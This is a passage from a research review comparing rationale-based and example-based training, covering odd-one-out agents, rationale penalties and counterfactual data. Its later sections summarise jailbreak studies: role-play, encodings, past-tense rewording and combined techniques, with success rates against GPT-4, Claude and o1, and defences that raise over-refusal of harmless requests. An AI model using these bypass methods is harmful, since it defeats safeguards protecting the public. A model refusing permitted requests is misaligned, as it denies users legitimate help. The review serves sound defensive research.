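$L_{\text{reward}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, $L_{\text{image}}$ penalises errors in reconstructing the picture of the room, and $L_{\text{text}}$ penalises wrong words in the explanation. The formula has no term linking the explanation to the choice of object, but both outputs use the same internal features, so a network that can predict "uniquely horizontal-striped" has already computed something useful for choosing. The agents get no explanations at test time.

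In a three-dimensional room, where an agent sees only part of the scene at once, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.5% for agents trained without them. Guessing among the four objects would give 25%. In the two-dimensional room, the figures were 91.3% with explanations and 61.9% without. Agents without explanations there solved the task when position was the relevant feature, partly learned colour, and learned little about texture or shape. In an easier version where only position or colour could matter, they learned just as fast as agents with explanations. So explanations helped most where the easy features solved only part of the task.

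### Three features that agree in training

During training in the key experiment, the target differs in colour, shape and texture from three matching objects. An agent can earn every reward by following any one of these features, so the right one can't be identified from the rewards. At test, one object has the odd colour, another the odd shape, a third the odd texture, and the fourth has no odd feature.

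Lampinen and colleagues trained four groups of agents, with three seeds (runs from different random starting points) per group. One group had no explanations, and the other three each predicted explanations that named a single feature.

| Feature | Chosen at test without explanations | Chosen at test after explanations naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
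| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, the easiest of the three features to learn. When the explanations named a feature, the agents followed it at least 86% of the time. The differences of 40, 63 and 71 points are far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which never exceeded 7.6 points. Three seeds is a small sample, but it is enough to be confident about the direction of the effect.

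The three groups with explanations had the same reward rule, the same network and about the same amount of text to predict. Only the feature named in the explanations differed, so extra training signal cannot explain why one group chose the odd shape and another the odd texture. However, a reinforcement learner creates its own experience by acting, so the groups may have trained on somewhat different episodes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, repeated the experiment with agents that only imitate an expert's recorded actions. These agents also followed whichever feature their explanations named. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, later used the same design to test safety training in language models.

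The reward had no single true cause for the agents to discover. An explanation that cited the target's unique texture was true, but two other explanations were equally true, and the researchers chose which one to give the agents. An agent trained this way learns what the writer of the explanations chose to emphasise, so a model might learn a surface cue just as readily if a specification emphasised it. The experiment didn't test consistently false explanations, so it doesn't show how much damage they would do.

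The experiment also had no adversary. The test objects' colours and shapes were plainly visible, whereas a jailbreak may hide the feature that the rule depends on. No group received extra training episodes in which the three features disagreed, although a developer using examples would add such episodes to address the problem. The experiment shows that explanations can resolve an ambiguity in the examples, but not that they do so better than more varied examples would.

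### Which explanations helped

Further experiments in the 2022 work tested why the explanations helped. Giving agents the explanations as input was no better than giving them none. When agents received the explanations as input and also had to predict them, the benefit shrank, presumably because an agent can copy the text to its output without learning anything about the objects. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in safety training by deleting the guidelines from the input.

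The explanation also had to fit what the agent was doing. In one variant, the agent predicted texts that were possible in the current room but unrelated to its own actions, and it learned the basic task much more slowly. In another, the texts came from any room at random and were useless, which rules out a benefit from predicting just any structured text. Reconstructing the whole image could not replace predicting explanations either, although an image contains far more information than a sentence.

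Explanations mattered most in a harder task with four trials per episode. In each of the first three, the agent could use a "magic wand" to change one feature of an object, then pick an object up and see whether it earned a reward. The agent had to work out which feature determined the reward in that episode and use that knowledge in the fourth trial. At the hard level, agents trained with explanations succeeded 90.5% of the time, against 24.6% for those trained without them. Agents trained with texts that didn't depend on their actions failed to learn this task. If this holds for chatbots, giving a reason specific to the request should teach more than attaching the same paragraph about safety to every refusal.

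The 2023 follow-up tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on a text version of the wand task. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test episode depended on the third. The model succeeded on this held-out feature only when the worked episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also wrote its own explanations and reasoning during the test, so the result doesn't separate the effect of reading them from the effect of writing them.

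### Following a rule or the nearest example

In the odd-one-out training, the examples did not show which feature was relevant. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, studied examples that do show this, using transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each input had two features, the first with value A or B and the second with value X or W. They gave the network AX and AW with one label and BW with another, then tested it on BX.

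The first feature alone explains all the labels, so a network that uses only that feature gives BX the same label as BW. A network that compares BX with the examples finds it equally similar to AX and BW, and splits its answers between the two labels. In a jailbreak, A could be a harmless request, B a harmful one, X a scene in a play and W plain wording. The model has learned to answer harmless requests in both forms and to refuse harmful ones in plain wording, and BX is a harmful request in a play. A model that follows the rule refuses BX, while one that compares it with the examples complies about half the time.

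Small transformers did both, depending on where the examples were. When they had learned the labels in training, and so stored them in their weights, they followed the rule completely. When the examples appeared only in the prompt (in-context learning), they split their answers evenly. With examples in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, while one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity. Chan and colleagues did not test what language models do with examples stored in their weights, because that would have required retraining them.

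This is encouraging for training on examples, since the small networks learned the rule from examples alone. But "rule" here means the fewest features that account for the labels. "Refuse if the word 'bomb' appears" is also a rule in this sense, and if the word perfectly predicts refusal in training, a preference for simple rules could lead a model to learn it. The AW examples prevent this in the experiment, because without them the two features would predict the label equally well.

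Model size is a poor guide to whether a language model applies definitions or copies examples. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on made-up words. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The models saw that "big one zud" becomes zud-or-um and had to give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the closest example gives wug-or-um. Eight models clearly preferred applying the definitions, six preferred copying and three were in between. Pythia-12B copied, although the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

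Yang and colleagues then tried to stop SmolLM2-1.7B from copying the misleading example. Further training on a billion tokens of text, including passages that define a term and later use it, made no difference. Adding synthetic documents that define word endings and then ask for words built from them did work. When these made up 3% of the training text, the probability of the copied answer fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model learned to write the correct form. In a smaller model, the researchers instead penalised attention to the misleading example. This shifted the balance between the copied and correct answers, but the model still couldn't produce the right word, so discouraging copying had not taught it the rule.

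The training had narrow effects. Exercises that define a label and then ask the model to use it raised accuracy by up to 17.6 points on new classification tasks with made-up labels, but did not improve accuracy on the word endings. The models trained had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may transfer more. Still, the results suggest that in synthetic document training, a model may need practice applying a kind of rule as well as text that states it.

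### One stated rule against a hundred examples

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) compared rules and examples more directly in *Programming by Backprop*. The rules were short programs, and they tested whether a model could work out a program's output without seeing its code in the prompt. The model trained in two stages, first on the code of 100 programs with worked examples of running them, then on only the code of 100 other programs. Qwen3-14B then worked out the outputs of programs from the second set correctly 37% of the time. Either stage alone helped little or not at all.

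After the first stage, which teaches the model how code relates to behaviour, training on one program's code did about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of that program. This comparison doesn't count the training in the first stage. Models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt. They learned less from descriptions in ordinary language than from code, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Safety specifications are written in ordinary language and are much less exact than a program.

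Another of these experiments used new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. The worked examples over-represented certain shifts, as text on the web does, and GPT-4o trained on them did worse on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results. Training on both the code and the skewed examples worked best, because the rule in the code corrected the examples' bias and the examples helped the model carry out the rule. However, an unfamiliar shift is closer to a new wording of an attack than to a new family of attacks.

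Enough examples can also teach a rule that is never stated. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch on synthetic family relations, including the rule that a father's father is a grandfather. With a data size of 50,000, accuracy on people absent from training was near zero. At 100,000 it jumped to 47.6%, and for simpler relations it reached about 95%. Testing only the smaller size would have wrongly suggested that examples cannot teach this rule.

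### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

A model may be much less able to use a rule after fine-tuning on it than when the rule is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One data set paired fictional celebrities with descriptions. The name always came first for one group, while both orders appeared for a second group. The test gave descriptions from the first group and asked for the names. Accuracy was close to perfect with the data in the prompt but near zero after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training.

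The difference was smaller on other tests, such as simple logical deductions and facts about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects. Fine-tuning did better on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. The researchers also had a language model write out what followed from the training data, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This closed most of the gap and often did better than the prompt. They tested only one model, but their result suggests that one way written reasons could help in safety training is by spelling out consequences of a rule that a model wouldn't use if it were fine-tuned on the rule alone.

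Prompting does not always generalize better than fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the same strings from artificial languages with exact grammars, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning was better at recognising new strings from the same language. On different languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the old one. The result may differ because this task involves recognising patterns rather than drawing conclusions from facts.

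In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), which reused the invented hierarchy and the celebrities, models trained on inferences written out in advance failed completely when the test used a new body of knowledge. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did better on both familiar and new structures, especially when a question needed several steps. This training helped somewhat on the celebrity reversals, where the training text contains no intermediate steps to reason through, but having the facts in the prompt still worked best.

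## Language and image tasks taught with human rationales

In the odd-one-out experiments, software could generate a true explanation for every choice because the researchers had written the rules of the task. Nobody can write such rules for film reviews or photographs of birds, so people have to supply the rationales, either by marking the words or pixels that justify a label or by writing a sentence that gives the reason.

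Researchers have mainly used these rationales to penalise a network for relying on features that people marked as irrelevant, to make a model select a passage and answer from that passage alone, or to train a model to write a reason along with its answer. The last method is the closest to training on reasoned refusals. Most of the language experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models far weaker than current chatbots, so the effect sizes are only of historical interest, but the ways rationales failed are still relevant to safety training.

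### Penalising the wrong features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the input features that should not affect the answer. For training example $n$ and feature $d$, the mark $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The network then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,s_{nd}^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad s_{nd}=\sum_k\frac{\partial\log\hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

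The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second penalizes wrong reasons, using the slope $s_{nd}$, which measures how much a small change in feature $x_{nd}$ would alter the network's log probabilities. Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Only marked features count, because $A_{nd}$ is zero for the rest. The third term discourages large parameters $\theta_i$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms, and Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms are about equal.

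The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 7 had a shade of 80. In the test, the shades were random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reaches on digits without squares.

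In a second task, two rules classified tiny coloured images equally well, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. The network always learned the corner rule until the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, and then it learned the top-row rule. They had to mark about 1,000 examples, or only 50 if every training batch included some of the marked ones.

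Pointing the network to a right feature helped more than ruling out a wrong one. When the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when it trained on labels alone. When they marked only the corners as irrelevant, accuracy on small data sets was lower than with labels alone.

The penalty also requires someone to know the cue, which is a serious limitation for unseen attacks. To get around this, the researchers trained a second network with a penalty on the features the first had used most. On the digits, this second network recovered normal accuracy although nobody had marked the squares. But the procedure produces a series of networks that rely on different features, and a person still has to decide which network relies on the right ones.

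Even when the marks are correct, a low penalty doesn't prove that a network ignores a feature. The slope describes only the effect of small changes to a training example, and it can be close to zero when the network is very confident. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) object in *Right for Better Reasons* that such slopes only approximate the boundary between one answer and another.

### Marking the right region

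In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) compared the 2017 penalty with training on labels alone in several small image tasks and found that the penalty rarely did better. They suggest that the loss terms for right answers and right reasons can push the parameters in opposite directions, so the network makes little progress on either.

In their own method, a person marks the part of the image that justifies the label. To distinguish schematic foxes from schematic cats, for example, the person marks the tip of the fox's triangular head or the curve of the cat's round one. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the network trains on labels as usual. In the second, the software blanks out everything outside the marked region, computes the network's features for what remains, and adjusts an extra layer so that the features of the whole image resemble those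 of the marked region.

To test resistance to a false cue, Tao and Shokri added a square to the top left of every fox image and the top right of every cat image, then removed the squares for the test. With 1,000 training images, accuracy was 60.1% with labels alone, 60.5% with the 2017 penalty and 72.8% with marked regions, compared with 50% for guessing. On photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size, accuracy with 60 training images was 69.8%, 73.3% and 87.8%, respectively.

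The marks reduced the cue's influence but did not remove it. Without the squares, the same method reached 90.3% on foxes and cats, so the false cue still lowered the score by more than 17 points, even though every rationale pointed away from it. The networks had only two or three layers of image filters and may not represent larger models well.

Tao and Shokri put the cost of a label at 1.2 cents per image and the cost of marking a region at another 3.6 cents. A set of 100 fox and cat images with both would cost $4.80 and gave 79.9% accuracy in the version without squares. Labels alone for 500 images would cost more, at $6, and gave lower accuracy, at 75.4%.

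Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, dispensed with human marks and applied the idea to full-sized vision models. A language model first lists visible parts and surroundings that help identify each class, such as wings and a long beak for a bird. An image-segmentation system then finds these in each training picture. Finally, fine-tuning moves the model's relevance map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the answer, towards the regions found. If $\Phi_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $S$ is the set of pixels that show a listed concept and $\bar S$ is the rest, the alignment loss is

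$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p-\frac{\beta}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first part rewards relevance on the concepts and the second penalises it everywhere else. A further term holds the model to the classes it already predicts, because without it the maps improve while accuracy falls.

Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes. On a test set of natural photographs that standard models misclassify, fine-tuning with concept masks raised a standard vision model's accuracy from 16.1% to 26.1%, while masks of the whole object raised it to 24.1%. The 2017 penalty, adapted for fine-tuning, helped less than concept guidance in these experiments. On synthetic images with rotated objects, the penalty raised accuracy from 40.3% to 44.8%, while concept guidance raised it to 52.2%.

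Averaged over four models, accuracy on the difficult photographs rose by 8.0 points for the 500 classes that the researchers had left out of fine-tuning and by 7.3 points for the classes they had included. This is good evidence that rationales can change how a model chooses features in general. But the models had learned all 1,000 classes before fine-tuning, and nobody altered the photographs in response to the new training, as an adaptive attacker would.

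Elisha and colleagues also removed parts of the loss one at a time. Accuracy on the difficult photographs stayed at 24.1% without the reward for relevance on the concepts, but fell to 19.1% without the penalty on other regions. So nearly all the benefit on these photographs came from penalising wrong reasons, contrary to what one would expect from Tao and Shokri's argument. On drawings and sculptures, which have fewer misleading backgrounds, the reward mattered more than the penalty.

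### Selecting the evidence before answering

A model can also split its work between a selector, which picks out part of the input, and a predictor, which answers from that part alone. If the selector leaves out a misleading sentence, the sentence can't affect the answer. Of these methods, this one comes closest to the stacking program's guarantee.

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested such models on five tasks. They built selectors and predictors from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and compared them with an ordinary BERT model that read the whole input. The attacks, used only in testing, added a sentence that did not change the right answer. Random words and unrelated sentences from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points. The stronger attack added a sentence that imitated the question or the review. For example, one passage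 supports the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, and the added sentence says that Jason Bourne was unmarried.

The table gives scores before and after the stronger attack. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the task of finding an answer in a passage, where they measure word overlap with the right answer.

| Task | Ordinary model | Selector without human rationales | Selector trained on human rationales |
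|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Judging an answer about a passage (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Rating a beer's appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | not tested |
| Rating a hotel's cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | not tested |

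When trained without human rationales, the selector lost less than 6 points on three tasks, while the ordinary model lost 7.7 to 34.3. But on hotel reviews, the selector did much worse than the ordinary model. When the researchers added a sentence calling the writer's car dirty or clean, it selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness, whatever they described, and passed the predictor little else that could correct the mistake.

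On all three tasks with human rationales, the selector trained on them lost 3.2 to 9.4 points more under attack than the selector trained without them. However, the two selectors scored nearly the same under attack. Human rationales had raised scores on ordinary inputs, and the attack erased that gain. A small drop can also make a model that starts with a low score look more robust than it is. On SQuAD, the ordinary model lost more than the selector trained without human rationales but still had the highest score under attack.

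Chen and colleagues traced the problem by checking which sentences the selector chose. On MultiRC, training on human rationales raised the selector's agreement with human-marked evidence from 15.8 to 36.1 out of 100, but it also raised the share of attack sentences selected from 35.8% to 58.7%. This is probably because the marked sentences tend to mention the same things as the question, and attack sentences are designed to do the same. A selector that learns to recognise sentences resembling the question will therefore select more of both.

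The same thing happened on FEVER with the attack sentence at the start of the passage. Training on human rationales raised the share of passages in which the selector chose the true evidence from 66% to 88%, but it also raised the share in which the selector chose the attack from 56% to 88%. When the selector chose the evidence and left out the attack, the predictor was right more than 91% of the time, with or without human rationales. But the selector trained on human rationales did this in only 11% of passages, compared with 32% for the selector trained without them.

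The remedy was a form of example training in which the researchers inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this cut the drop for the selector trained on human rationales from 8.8 points to 3.9. The share of passages in which it chose the evidence but not the attack sentence rose from 11% to 64%. Training on unrelated sentences therefore helped against sentences written to resemble the question. The benefit transferred from a weak attack to a stronger one, although both work by inserting a sentence.

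### Writing a reason before the answer

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable results for language in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, either to give only an answer or to write a short reason and then the answer. People wrote the reasons used for training. For example, the reason for the claim that the crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells is that the bell is famous for a large crack in its side.

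Each training set had 1,000 examples with a false cue that perfectly predicted the answer. In one set, every offensive social media post mentioned a username and no harmless post did. The main experiments used four cues: text length, a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership in a group that another model had formed from the texts. People would struggle to notice the last cue. In the test data, the cues no longer predicted the answer. The table shows test accuracy after training without and with a cue, averaged over the four cues.

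| Task | Answer only | Reason, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible of two sentences | 97.0 → 91.9 | 95.6 → 91.7 |
| Checking a claim | 84.2 → 69.1 | 85.0 → 79.1 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 91.6 → 71.4 | 89.2 → 84.4 |
| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0 → 67.9 | 75.0 → 70.4 |

Writing reasons reduced the damage from the cue in all four tasks, by 1.2 to 15.4 points. The average correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Unlike the penalty on marked features, this method does not require anyone to know what the cue is. The people who wrote the reasons explained the answer and had no need to mention verb tense or text length.

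The benefit depended on model size. Averaged over all tasks and cues, reasons added 6.9 points of accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.8 for one with 2.7 billion parameters. When there was no cue, reasons lowered accuracy by 1.75 points for the large model and 13.2 for the small one. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models are poor at writing explanations, so the extra task interferes with the main one.

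Explanations written by a model also helped. Given ten human examples and the correct answers, GPT-3 wrote explanations for the rest of the training data. These raised accuracy by 8.3 points on claim checking and 10.1 points on sentence pairs, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. This is encouraging for safety training, where developers usually have a model write the reasons.

### Editing the examples instead

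Examples alone can also show which feature matters if they come in pairs that differ only in that feature. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports movie, one worker called a scene one of the "wildest" instead of one of the "worst" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

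The pairs remove false cues by making them equally common under both labels. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones, so a classifier learns to associate it with negative reviews. The workers reverse each review's verdict but leave the word in place, which adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. In the combined data, "horror" appears 100 times with each label and no longer predicts the label. As with written reasons, nobody needs to identify the cue beforehand.

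A simple classifier that weighs individual words got 85.1% of original reviews right after training on 3,400 of them, but only 54.3% of rewritten ones. When half of the 3,400 training reviews were rewritten ones, it got 83.7% of originals and 87.3% of rewritten reviews right. BERT got 95.1% of rewritten reviews right after training on 3,400 paired originals and rewrites, but only 88.3% after training on 19,000 originals.

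The rewritten test reviews came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so part of this gain may come from learning the workers' style. BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Results on text from other sources are more convincing. Training on the pairs instead of the same number of originals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The pairs did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of classifier.

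Editing is slow, however. Each review took about five minutes to rewrite, and the whole project, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778. Asking editors to change as little as possible may also limit what a model can learn. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They had a language model write looser variants, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than the hand-edited reviews did.

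An edited pair contains much the same information as a marked rationale, because the changed words are the ones that justify the label. In safety training, the equivalent is a harmful request next to a harmless one with the same sensitive words, like those Liu and colleagues generated. Kaushik and colleagues' results are therefore a strong argument against comparing principle training only with unpaired examples. Ludan and colleagues made that weaker comparison, so their experiment doesn't show whether written reasons would beat well-chosen pairs.

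### When rationales help

Rationales are most useful when a model would otherwise rely heavily on a false cue. On one task, Ludan and colleagues varied how strongly the cue correlated with the answer in training. Writing reasons improved accuracy over answering alone only when the correlation was above about 0.8, and reduced it below that. Methods that mark features or regions also need someone who knows which ones the model should use or ignore. Developers may know this for a familiar cue such as the word "bomb", but they can't mark the features of a disguise that nobody has invented yet.

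The rationale must also explain why the answer is right for that particular example. Ludan and colleagues tested this by giving each example a reason from another example with the same answer. Across two tasks, these mismatched reasons raised accuracy by 2.85 points over no reasons, while the proper ones raised it by 10.25 points. So about a quarter of the benefit came from something other than the content of the reasons. Safety studies that compare long reasoned refusals with one-line refusals need a similar control.

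Alexis Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples and tested it on questions for which common cues give the wrong answer. Training with each example's own reason raised accuracy by 2.0 points, while shuffling the reasons among examples lowered it by 2.5. Their shuffling could pair an example with a reason written for a different answer, which may be why it was more damaging.

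Even a faithful rationale is unlikely to help if the model doesn't use it to decide. Alexis Ross and colleagues trained their models to give the answer first and the reason afterwards, so the written reason could not affect the answer. Training on reasons sometimes helped when data were scarce, but with more data it tended to increase reliance on false cues. The order is a plausible cause of the difference from the results of Ludan and colleagues, whose model wrote its reason first. It may not be the only cause, because Ross's models had at most 774 million parameters and the cues already existed in the data.

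Chen and colleagues' selectors went further and made the answer depend entirely on the rationale, which protects the model only when the rationale is right. When the selector chose the attack sentence and missed the true evidence, accuracy on FEVER fell to about 74%, compared with 77.9% for the ordinary model that read the full input.

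## How far training on attack examples carries to new attacks

Training evidence selectors on data with random Wikipedia sentences added made them better at ignoring sentences written to mislead them, so examples can protect a model against attacks somewhat different from those it trained on. Jailbreaks show how far that protection extends, because researchers have tried role-play, ciphers, automated searches and human attackers on the same kinds of model. Most of the tests used chatbots from 2023 and 2024 or open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current systems, but the pattern of what carries over to new attacks is still informative.

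### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an influential explanation of why safety training fails on new attacks. A language model learns to read codes, foreign languages and odd formats from the huge, varied body of text it first trains on. Safety training uses far less data, so the model can understand some inputs that are unlike anything in its safety training, and it follows harmful instructions in them without refusing. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. They distinguish it from competing objectives, where an attack makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

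"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports tests of about 30 attack methods on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, with the responses labelled by hand. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The most effective role-play attack got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the requests and Claude to answer none. On 317 further requests, GPT-4 answered 86% and Claude again answered none.

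Claude's resistance did not extend to other kinds of attack. An encoding attack succeeded on 38% of the 32 requests and a combination of several techniques on 84%. Every request succeeded with at least one method. Claude also refused a harmless request in the role-play format, which suggests it had learned to reject the format itself. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of either model, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect.

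Attacks that combined techniques were the most effective overall. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this to mismatched generalization too: a model may resist two techniques separately but fail when an attacker uses both, because the combination lies outside its safety training.

A more capable model can be easier to attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoded requests and mostly gave unclear responses, while GPT-4 could read them and answered 34% of them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument is about the breadth of safety data, so it applies equally to written reasons that accompany only a narrow range of requests.

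### A change of tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests often answer them when they are simply rephrased as questions about the past. A language model rewrote each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times, and an attack counted as successful if any version obtained a harmful answer. Against GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single rewritten version succeeded 57% of the time. Under a second judge that required specific harmful details, GPT-4o's rate was 65% rather than 88%. The success rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B.

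The success of rewording harmful requests in the past tense shows that extensive refusal training had not taught these models to judge a request by what the answer would let someone do. The attack worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain more telltale words. If so, the models were refusing partly because of those words. However, tense can matter to the right response, because some questions about the past are harmless questions about history.

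The researchers then tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo resist the attack by training it on examples. They made 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired each version with the same one-line refusal, and mixed these examples with ordinary conversations. They tested the attack on the other 50 requests and measured how often the model refused harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Success of past-tense attack | Over-refusal |
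|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair shows that the model could refuse these requests and had lacked only suitable data. It isn't evidence of generalization to an unseen attack, because the training and test requests used the same tense and came from the same rewriting procedure. Over-refusal was also a substantial problem. Harmless past-tense questions included for contrast, like the edited pairs of film reviews, might have reduced it, but the fine-tuning data contained none.

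Refusal training carries over to some changes that look much larger than a change of tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier findings that refusals learned in English extend to other languages. They suggest that a model's internal representations of a request are similar across languages, but that different tenses need different representations. This fits the bound of Dai and colleagues, in which robustness carries over to altered inputs when the alteration barely changes the network's features. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not measure the representations, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

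Training on written policies did not prevent the failure either. OpenAI had trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies before answering, yet the past-tense attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% to o1-mini. Both rates were 50% under the stricter judge, and many of the answers were less specific than those of earlier models. The past-tense result is therefore a strong reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but it gives little support to the claim that training on principles would work better.

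### Multiplying a few observed attacks

If a developer can't foresee every attack, one alternative is to learn quickly from those that succeed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six attack strategies. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful attack. The model summarised the strategy and made 1,000 attempts to imitate the attack with other harmful requests. They then used the imitations and a set of harmless queries to fine-tune a classifier, a separate model that reads each message before the chatbot does and blocks suspected attacks.

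Averaged over three chatbots, the classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks using the observed strategies and by 93.6% for attacks using new variants of them. A variant might use a different code or put the request in a different setting. These are relative reductions, so if half of each kind of attack had succeeded before, 0.2% of attacks using the observed strategies and 3.2% of those using variants would succeed afterwards.

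Training the fine-tuned classifier on all of the imitations, rather than none, cut the share of attacks it let through from about 12% to about 1.3%, counting known strategies and variants together. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently than writing more of them.

Peng and colleagues also tested filters that search for text patterns. These did well on the observed strategies but lost far more of their effectiveness on the variants than the classifier did. Both defences learned from the same kind of data, so the difference must come from what each learned from it. The filters could match only surface text, while the classifier could use features that the variants shared with the original attacks.

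The classifier refused hardly any more harmless queries than before, but those queries were all ordinary messages to a chatbot. The test included no harmless requests in jailbreak form, so it does not address Maple and colleagues' concern that a defence may learn to reject the form of a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues observed an example of every strategy they tested, so their results do not cover a new family of attacks. The first successful attack gets through by design, which they consider acceptable only where a single harmful answer does limited damage.

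### Families left out of training

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing unseen attacks. They trained on plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and attacks from an automated search, then tested nine kinds of attack, six of which were absent from training. With 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of attacks that OpenChat-3.5 rejected from 43.2% to 99.6%. But the fine-tuned model answered only 10.8% of ordinary harmless requests, so its high rejection rate is weak evidence of generalization.

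Their own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It selects some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and learns how much to strengthen or weaken each one's output. With the same 120 examples, OpenChat-3.5 rejected 97.4% of attacks and still answered 97.0% of ordinary requests. Its refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 4.0% to 7.6%. The 97.4% includes the three kinds of attack used in training, but fewer than 60 of the 2,115 test attacks got through, so the method probably did not fail widely on the other six kinds.

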